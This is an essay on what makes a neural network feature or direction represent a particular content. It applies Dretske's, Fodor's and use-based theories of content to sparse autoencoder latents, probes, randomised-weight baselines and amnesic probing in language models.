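# What makes a neural network feature represent something: theories of content applied to units and directions

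## Features as things that stand for something

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. They often describe their findings in terms of meaning, saying that one part of the network represents dogs and another represents French text. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what makes a brain state represent one thing rather than another, or anything at all. Some now ask the same question about artificial networks.

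One claim from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) can serve as the test case. The paper reported that a direction in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized language model of the AI company Anthropic, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all the text on which it was most active refers to the bridge. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, added that the direction also responds to the bridge in Japanese, Greek and several other languages, and in an image. The company concluded that such features are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world".

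For the direction to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, something must connect that list of numbers to the bridge. It must also make the direction represent the bridge itself, rather than the words "Golden Gate Bridge", San Francisco, or famous landmarks in general.

### Inside the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at any depth is a running total of what the earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call this total the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel, since later layers can use what earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities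 for the next token.

A unit is a single neuron, or a single entry in an activation vector. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units might encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this picture did not hold for larger models. Many researchers now suspect that networks store more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the activation vector. The sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products measures how far the activation points in that direction. A unit is the special case of a direction with only one non-zero entry.

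There are two common ways to find an interesting direction. One is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activations. The researcher picks the property beforehand, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, then labels a set of examples and tests whether the probe can learn to predict the labels.

The other way needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

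*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f*(*x*) is zero or a positive number that sets how much of that direction to use. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large totals of *f*, so nearly all of the *f*(*x*) are zero for any one token. Each element of the dictionary is called an SAE latent. Templeton and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, of about 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and roughly 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The bridge direction belongs to latent number 31,164,353. People named it by looking at the text that activated it most. The technique has since spread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents SAEs as a principled example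 of how to extract features and discusses newer multi-layer methods alongside them.

Latent number 31,164,353 is part of the SAE, which calculates the latent's activity from activations that Claude 3 Sonnet has already produced. The language model itself contains only an activation vector with more or less of a certain direction in it. To investigate whether that direction matters to the model's own computation, researchers change an activation and observe the effect. Ablation removes something from the activation, patching replaces it with a value from elsewhere (typically from a run on a different input), and steering adds more of a direction, which in the bridge's case made Claude bring up the bridge in reply to almost anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such tests as evidence about whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour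 on a specified range of inputs.

### Vehicles and contents

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the post that accompanied a public demonstration of the steered model, describes "millions of concepts that activate" and calls them "features". Two sentences later, it says that a specific combination of neurons activates. A combination of neurons can activate, but it is harder to see how the concept of a bridge could, if a concept is what the neurons are supposed to be about.

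The slip is common and older than SAEs. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two founding papers of the field. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, usually used "feature" for something a neuron fires in the presence of, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but elsewhere in the same paper features are directions in activation space.

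Williams's remedy is the distinction philosophers already drew between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a unit's activation or a direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, whether an object, a property, a relation, a fact or an action. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Separating the two makes "what does this model represent?" and "which part of the model does the representing?" different research questions, which may need different methods. The word "feature" is best kept for a candidate vehicle, meaning a unit, direction or latent for which someone has proposed a content.

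*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of vehicle that are called features, including linear directions, SAE dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits. Researchers can intervene on all of them, but interventions act only on the vehicle, not on what it represents. The philosopher Frances Egan makes the general point in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation has all its effects through its vehicle. An experimenter who ablates a direction therefore still has to argue from the result to a claim about content.

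### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, calling something a "representation" often doesn't imply that it stands for anything. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a thin use in which any internal state of a network counts as a representation, so the word just means "intermediate activation". This use is close to how the field defines itself. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote the 2015 paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced deep learning as "representation-learning", a series of steps that turn raw input into increasingly abstract encodings.

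This usage is fine in engineering. But in the thin sense, every activation vector on every token would count as a representation, whether or not it was about anything. The claim that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge could then hardly be false, and it would have little to do with the bridge.

Harding's own interest is in the sense cognitive scientists use, where representations explain how a system does what it does. Suppose that BERT, a language model from 2018, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if some state inside BERT stands for a part of speech, that state misrepresented "waltzes", and the mistake led BERT to reject the sentence. The explanation may well be false, but "there was an activation vector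 at layer nine" would not imply any of these things. The explanation also implies that the model would have done worse at the task if it had not represented parts of speech.

The two senses are related. Williams and colleagues suspect that machine-learning researchers chose the word "representation" because they assume that activations encode information the network can use. Landau and Keren also see the overlap, but they object when evidence that is good enough for the engineering sense is used to support a claim about what a model represents in the stronger, explanatory sense. It is unclear how much agreement to hope for. *Use and usability* (2026), a collaboration spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, acknowledges that there may be no single concept of representation that satisfies even all of its own authors. The claim that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge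 is interesting only in the explanatory sense, and it needs to be defended in that sense.

### Why any content, and why this one

Philosophers usually break the defence into two parts. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2022, calls them the representational status question and the content-determination question. The first is what makes a state a representation at all, and the second is what gives it its particular content.

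Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that many cognitive scientists think activity in the visual cortex represents something, while very few would say the same of an individual ion channel. Place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, are widely thought to represent places and not, say, days of the week. We would like a principle behind these judgments.

The status question, whether a direction represents anything at all, arises for every direction in the residual stream. Even a random direction yields a number for every token, and across enough text that number will correlate with something. If the bridge direction has content and the random one has none, something must explain the difference. The content question is whether the bridge direction represents the bridge, the bridge's name, or the tourist attractions of San Francisco. Evidence that helps answer one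 question can leave the other open. If ablating the direction changes the model's output, that is some reason to think the direction has a role in the computation, but the result may be compatible with all three contents.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, wants a single account of why a state represents and why it represents what it does, though others treat these as separate questions. He asks what gives a state its content, which is different from asking how anyone could find out what that content is. The top-activating examples for a latent are evidence about its content, but that does not show that they *constitute* it. The label cannot constitute it either. The phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" is about the bridge because English speakers use it that way, and a researcher who labels a latent with the phrase borrows that meaning. The dispute is over whether the direction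 had any such content before it was labeled.

### Room for error

The simplest theory of content, the crude causal theory that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot explain error. In the Stanford entry's example, a small fox causes Joan to form a belief of a type that cats usually cause. Intuitively, she has made a mistake. But on the crude theory, beliefs of that type are about everything that causes them, including foxes, so the content of her belief is *a cat or a small fox is present*, which is true. The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a correct representation of a broader disjunction. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

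Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge direction also responds, more weakly, to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post from the weeks after the paper's release, argues that by Anthropic's own scoring, the bridge is irrelevant to the median text that activates the direction. It also argues that the label fits only the very strongest activations, which it estimates by eye to be under a tenth of the total. The direction may represent the bridge and often be slightly wrong, or it may represent something broader and usually be right. A complete record of when it is active would be consistent with both interpretations, but a theory on which a direction represents whatever activates it always implies the second.

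One reason not to give up on the possibility of error is that we would lose determinate content too. Egan argues that neither is possible without the other. If there is no fact about which conditions a state is supposed to match, it can't fail to match them, and it doesn't represent anything in particular. Fred Dretske, who based his theory of content on information, similarly distinguished representation, which can be wrong, from indication, which can't. In his strict sense, a state indicates a fire only if there is a fire.

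A second, practical reason is that misrepresentation explains failure, as Shea points out. A man who thinks it is not yet eight o'clock may miss his train because of that mistake. Much interpretability work tries to explain a model's wrong answers in the same way, for example by saying that the model misrepresented a word as a verb. That explanation works only if an internal state can be wrong about the word. Harding therefore includes the possibility of misrepresentation among three criteria for representing a property. The other two are that the state carries information about the property and that the model uses this information.

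The condition requires only that a vehicle could be wrong, so a direction that has never been wrong can still represent. A vehicle can also be wrong without its content being false, because some content is directive, meaning that it specifies what to do or output rather than describing how things are. Martínez observes that a command cannot misrepresent anything, though it can be one that should not be obeyed.

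Theories of content disagree about where the standard of correctness comes from. Informational theories tie content to what a vehicle's activity reliably indicates. Causal theories tie it to what causes the activity, and add a condition to exclude the wrong causes. Fodor, for example, proposes that foxes trigger a state that represents cats only because cats trigger it, and not the other way round. Functional-role theories tie content to the vehicle's relations to inputs, other vehicles and outputs. Teleosemantics, which Martínez calls by far the most popular programme, ties it to function, usually to what the vehicle has acquired the function of indicating or bringing about through selection or learning. Structural theories start from maps, where relations among the marks preserve relations among the places.

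Shea's own account combines correlation, structure and function. Egan doubts that any such relation fixes content by itself. When a frog snaps at a fly, a theorist interested in the frog's place in its habitat will say that its internal state represents a fly, while one interested in how its visual system works may prefer *small dark moving thing*. Egan thinks the choice depends on what each theorist is trying to explain. On this view, "the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a useful gloss on a computation in Claude that could, strictly, be described without it.

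## Carrying information about a concept

The most natural reason to say that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge is that its activity is a good guide to whether the text is about the bridge. Informational and causal theories try to build an account of content from this idea. Suppose that a researcher has labelled a unit "dog" and tested it on 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 concern dogs and 100 concern wolves. The unit fires on 900 of the dog inputs, 90 of the wolf inputs and nothing else. The label implies that the unit represents dogs and misrepresents the 90 wolf inputs it fires on, but it is not obvious that anything in these numbers, or in the causes behind them, makes that true.

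### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's theory dates from 1981 and builds on everyday signs, such as smoke carrying information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply it to language models. For the dog unit, the argument would run:

1. A state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the background conditions, the probability of a dog when the state occurs is 1.
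2. A type of state represents what it carries information about at the end of a learning period.
3. At the end of its learning period, the unit fired only for dogs.
4. Therefore the unit represents dogs, and still does when a wolf later sets it off.

The learning period is there to allow for error, since a state can keep a content it acquired earlier and so be false.

In the sample, when the unit fires, the probability of a dog is only 900/990, or about 0.91, while the probability of a dog or a wolf is 1. If training looked like the sample, the unit never carried the information that a dog was present, and its content is at best *dog or wolf*. We could require high probability instead of certainty, but Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why the threshold should be 0.95 and not 0.949. A lower threshold also wouldn't exclude *dog or wolf*, which is always at least as probable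 as *dog*.

One of Fodor's two objections to Dretske's learning period, as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is that no principled line separates learning from having learned. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly for years, and it is hard to say when they have finished learning them. This is less of a problem for a network, since its weights stop being updated at a known step. But language models usually go through a second phase of fine-tuning, and the theory would have to specify which phase counts.

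Fodor's other objection carries over intact. Had a wolf turned up just before the end of training, the unit would have fired. The training is therefore as good a lesson in *dog or wolf* as in *dog*. With a child this is conjecture, but a researcher can load the network's final weights, show it a wolf and see. It is tempting to answer that the people who ran the training meant the unit to learn about dogs. That explains the unit's content by the content of their intentions, when the aim was to explain content without assuming any. (Teleosemantics looks for the standard in the unit's function instead.)

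### The disjunction problem in bits

Interpretability researchers rarely get certainty, and a graded measure of information suits their data better. The mutual information between a concept *C* and a unit *U* is the amount by which learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*C*; *U*) = Σ *p*(*c*, *u*) log₂ [*p*(*c*, *u*) / (*p*(*c*) *p*(*u*))]

The sum has four terms, one for each combination of concept (present or absent) and unit (firing or silent). In each term, *p*(*c*, *u*) is the share of inputs with that combination, and *p*(*c*) *p*(*u*) is the share we would expect if concept and unit were unrelated. The total is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. It is zero if concept and unit are unrelated.

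Dog inputs that make the unit fire are 0.09 of the sample. If firing were independent of dogs, they would be 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.0099 of it, so they contribute 0.09 × log₂(0.09 / 0.0099) = 0.287 bits. Wolf inputs that make the unit fire contribute −0.030, dog inputs that don't contribute −0.032, and non-dog inputs that don't contribute 0.121, for a total of about 0.35 bits. For *dog or wolf*, the corresponding terms are 0.315, 0, −0.035 and 0.134, which add up to about 0.41 bits.

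| Candidate content | Probability when the unit fires | Information (bits) | Wrong firings | Wrong silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.91 | 0.35 | 90 | 100 |
| Dog or wolf | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 110 |
| One of the 990 inputs that make this unit fire | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

If a unit represents whatever it carries the most information about, this one represents *dog or wolf* rather than *dog*, and its 90 apparent mistakes about wolves are correct responses. This is the disjunction problem. The unit still misses some dogs and wolves. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, Robert Cummins treats such misses as a separate difficulty for causal theories, because not every cat causes the state that is supposed to mean *cat*. But a sufficiently contrived content removes the misses too. Under the content in the last row of the table, the unit is never wrong and carries 0.47 bits, the most that a unit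 with this firing rate could carry about anything.

The result seems right for this particular unit, which fires on 90% of dogs and 90% of wolves and so does nothing to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone who mixes up dogs and foxes even in good conditions may only have a representation of the dog family. But we could broaden the content in the same way to accommodate every error, including rare ones that we would like to call errors.

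Mutual information does better than probability here. Roche and Sober prove that a theory which selects the most probable content will always favor the disjunction, whereas a measure based on mutual information favors it only for some patterns of firing. If the unit had fired on just 10 of the 100 wolves, it would have carried 0.38 bits about *dog* and 0.37 about *dog or wolf*, so the 10 firings would have counted as mistakes. Oddly, if the unit fired on enough additional wolves, its content would become *dog or wolf* and none of those firings would be mistakes. *Dog* also scores highest only if someone has already excluded contrived contents like the one in the last row.

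A theory of content must also specify how far back along the causal chain the content lies. A dog affects the unit through pixels or tokens and then the activations of earlier layers, and in an ordinary network those inputs completely determine the unit's activity. The unit therefore carries at least as much information about the pattern of pixels as about the dog. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem. They examined eight basic probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them, and found that some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both. They eventually constructed a measure that squares the probabilities and passes both tests, but they don't recommend it, because nothing explains why squares should matter and it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test.

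*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue written for interpretability researchers, describes a hypothetical network whose horse vector sometimes activates for a cow at night. A researcher looking for a vector that is active when, and only when, horses are involved would reject the right one or conclude that it stands for several unrelated things. A commenter replied that the mistake would show in the network's predictions. If the network predicts that a horse will be visible once the lights are on, it mistook the cow for a horse. If it splits its prediction between brown fur and black-and-white patches, *horse or cow at night* may be the better description of the vector. I think this test is reasonable, but it relies on more than the link between the vector and its causes.

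Not every off-target firing is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs without making them believe anything false.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory on which a state could be wrong often and still keep its content. He dropped the counting of cases and looked at how the causal links depend on one another. Applied to the unit, his argument is:

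1. It is a law that dogs cause the unit to fire.
2. Anything else that causes it to fire does so only because dogs do. Without the dog link, the other links would vanish, but the dog link would survive without them.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment and is not just a matter of which link came first.
4. A state that meets these conditions with respect to dogs represents dogs.
5. Therefore the unit represents dogs, and its wolf firings are errors.

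If the premises are true, what the unit represents depends on two counterfactuals, not on whether it fires on 10 wolves or 90. If dogs stopped setting off the unit, wolves would stop too, but if wolves stopped, dogs would still set it off.

In a network, a researcher can try to test this by adjusting the weights until the unit ignores wolves and seeing whether it still fires on dogs, then starting again from the original weights and doing the reverse. But the result can depend on how the link is broken. Suppose the unit takes its input from earlier units that respond to fur and muzzles. Cutting those connections would silence it for dogs and wolves alike. Adding a connection that suppresses the unit whenever floppy ears or a collar are present might silence it for most dogs but not for wolves. Both edits break the dog link, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the wolf link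 depends on it. We could say that the smallest edit counts, but "smallest" might mean the fewest weights changed or the least total change, and Fodor's conditions don't settle which. Researchers can therefore find out what would happen under any edit they can specify, but this doesn't establish which edit bears on content.

Fodor excludes dependence through history because of cases like Pavlov's conditioning experiments, where the bell causes salivation only because food did so first, yet salivation does not mean *food*. Retraining the network from scratch without dogs in the training data, to see whether wolves still activate the unit, would therefore test the wrong kind of dependence.

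Some objections to Fodor's theory are stronger for networks than for brains. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a microelectrode could trigger the brain state for dogs whether or not dogs ever did, which violates the requirement that all other causes depend on dogs. This is mostly hypothetical for brains, but researchers routinely do the equivalent to networks through steering. A defender of Fodor could count only causes that arrive through the network's normal input. That wouldn't answer Adams and Aizawa's example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. If a state responds to both in the same way, breaking either link breaks the other. Because the dependence runs in both directions, the theory selects neither mineral as the state's content. The same may be true of the dog unit, which responds equally to dogs and wolves.

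The distality problem returns as well. If we changed how dogs look, dogs would no longer activate the unit, but the old pattern of pixels still would. The dog link depends on the pixel link and not the reverse, so by Fodor's own conditions the unit represents the pixels. With many different patterns, or with text in several languages, there may be no single link on which the rest depend, and then the theory gives the unit no content at all. (For a language model, the route from dogs to the unit also runs through what people have written about dogs.)

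### Information in networks that have learned nothing

On either theory, a reliable link between a vehicle and a concept is at least a promising start. Such links are easy to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found them in language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in several ways. One version replaced every weight with random noise matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model first assigns to tokens, and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. They then trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens of text.

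To score the results, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated the latent. As a control, the researchers fed a trained Pythia model a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

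The control scored near chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the randomised versions did worse.

Individual latents help explain this. One latent from an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a fully randomised model, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, though Llama explained it as responding to people or entities in authority. Random weights scramble a token's vector consistently, so a direction can still pick the token out. In the trained models, latents from later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had good explanations. Latents in the randomised models did not become more complex in this way.

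Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one, and they report earlier results that showed a difference. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores separated trained from random models with a single layer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because a word is a rare event that already corresponds to a concept, while a knight fork in chess need not be rare or visible in any one move.

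The "trainers" latent does carry information about the word, which is awkward for a theory of content. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that if representing just means carrying information, language models face no special obstacle to doing it, and by the same reasoning neither does a model with random weights. A random model predicts text very badly, so representations in the explanatory sense would have little to explain, even if one accepts that the model represents many words in the informational sense. Information that a probe can decode may not affect what the network does.

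In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE but not the language model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small trained model from Google. In their most successful variant, each SAE direction started at random and was kept at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single latent was used to predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. In that test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but leave French as its answer for the language Parisians speak.

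A similarity of 0.8 leaves over a third of a direction's squared length free to change, so the directions are not very random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. Yet at one setting, the frozen SAE still predicted concepts from a single latent as well as the ordinary one did, with a score of 0.70. They attribute this to the number of latents, since some among tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

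They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many each SAE recovered. Three of the four SAE designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. Still, a high score alone is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model has learned.

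### Whether relations can fix the content

Perhaps it is a mistake to consider one unit at a time. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes that a unit's relations to other units can determine what it represents, without an outside interpreter. Lässig is interested in consciousness, and in the idea that a brain state for seeing a red square could not equally be one for seeing a green triangle. The paper defines the ambiguity of a representation *R* as *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about its interpretation *I* that remains once we know *R*, which is zero when only one interpretation is left.

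The experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits, with ten output units, one per digit. Lässig scrambled the order of the units and tried to work out which was which from the weights alone. Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of units, then compared the resulting ten-by-ten grid with a reference grid averaged from five networks whose order was known. A computer tried all 3,628,800 orderings and kept the best match.

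The method correctly identified every unit in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. It got 38% right in networks with standard training, where guessing would get 10%. Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well. In a separate test on the input units, a trained decoder estimated each pixel's distance from the centre of the image and explained up to 84% of the variance.

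One objection is that the reference grid is itself an outside interpreter. Lässig replies that the grid is not an arbitrary convention like an image file format, because it captures a structure that different networks share, including networks with different hidden layers. This shared structure is a real finding and partly answers the objection. But somebody had to label the reference networks, and the method was given the ten digits in advance as the candidates. Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure ambiguity given this context, and hopes that a more general decoder could infer the context too.

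The difference between the two kinds of training is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. If relations among the output units fix their content, the unit for 3 in a standard network has much less definite content than its counterpart in one trained with dropout, even though both networks recognise 3s equally well. Lässig concludes that ambiguity and performance are largely independent. One could as easily conclude that the unit gets its content from something besides these relations.

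Using the method did not require deciding whether a unit represents *3* or *3, or an 8 that looks like a 3*. The similarities between the units' weights are the same on either reading, so they cannot show whether a unit that fires on a badly written 8 has made a mistake. Landau and Keren raise the same difficulty for the claim that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. They argue that two models may arrange their inputs in similar ways without anything in the arrangement to distinguish a correct representation from an error.

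## Being used by later computation

Even an untrained network can carry information about a word, so carrying information doesn't seem to be enough for representation. Many theorists also require that later parts of the system use the information, because a state that later computation doesn't use can't explain the network's answers. Use might also help determine when a representation is correct. Suppose both dogs and wolves make a unit fire, but what later layers do in response is appropriate only for dogs. Firing at a wolf might then count as a mistake.

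### Present, usable and used

*Use and usability* distinguishes between information that is present in a state, information that a later process could read, and information that a later process does read. The signals leaving the retina contain what the brain needs to recognise an object, but no simple decoder can extract the object's identity from them. Later visual areas can put this information into a format that is easier to read, but they can't add to it, because processing a signal can only preserve or lose the information it carries.

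Whether information is readable depends on the reader, just as an encrypted file is readable only with the key. Researchers usually use a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of activations, because much of a neural network's own processing works that way. This is a guess about how later parts of the network read information, and it may be too strict or too generous. Information can also be readable without being relevant. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form and have no need for it.

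Information can reach a model's output scores without affecting its answer. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the correct answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final state equals *Z*. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2, then picks the higher score. Answer 1 scores −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0, although a probe could read *Z* perfectly. Whether the model uses *Z* depends on what we count as its output. Applying softmax to the scores gives answer 1 a probability of about 0.12 when *Z* is 0 and 0.27 when *Z* is 1, so a model that sampled its answers would be sensitive to *Z*.

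Activations can also carry information before the network uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares Pythia models at different stages of training and finds that the activations carry whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural before the model's own output layer expresses it. In the one-billion-parameter model, replacing the output layer from training step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss by 1.50 nats. If representing requires use, activations could gain content merely because the output layer changed. This seems odd, but perhaps no odder than the case in *Use and usability* of someone who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound and only later learns enough of the language to respond to it.

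### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that label the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

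A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorise almost any labelling. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

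The control task has problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but has one fixed label in the control task, so the task is pure memorisation and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the study's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. Part of the trouble is that the random labels depend on which word is present, which the activations encode, so a probe's success on the control task partly reflects information in the activations.

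Researchers still use such controls, often adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes might only be detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from. It used a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the real probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases.

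Even a selective probe doesn't show what the network does with the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then trained probes to tell past tense from present.

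In one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers repeated the test for subject number and object number. Across four types of network and all three properties, removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 61–64%, but was still nearly the same whether or not the training data varied in tense. In an artificial task, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained the letter *c*, even though *c* was inserted at random and was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

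These results show that a network can carry information its task doesn't require. The network may still use that information, since tense could influence the answers without ever having improved them. To find out, one has to remove the information and see whether the answers change.

### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. They deleted the directions the classifier relied on and trained another classifier on what remained, repeating this until the classifiers did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

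| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

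Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but deleting this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion harmed BERT's predictions, although six cases could reveal only a very strong correlation.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations does nearly as much damage as deleting the chosen ones. The accuracy of 94% is also unusual, because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy before any deletion was about 57%. Deleting grammatical relations then did exactly as much damage as deleting random directions, while deleting information about where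 phrases end now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the control. Phrase boundaries also mattered somewhat more in the middle layers, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT never uses them.

The kind of damage is more informative than the amount. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a" when the word was hidden and coarse part of speech was deleted. Its accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. We would expect these mistakes if later computation used the deleted directions to determine what sort of word to produce.

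The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild the rest. It can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the approach with two methods that delete more precisely. In two of its three cases, random deletion had done more damage than the original method, so by Elazar and colleagues' standard those results were no evidence of use. Random deletion did not do more damage than the newer methods.

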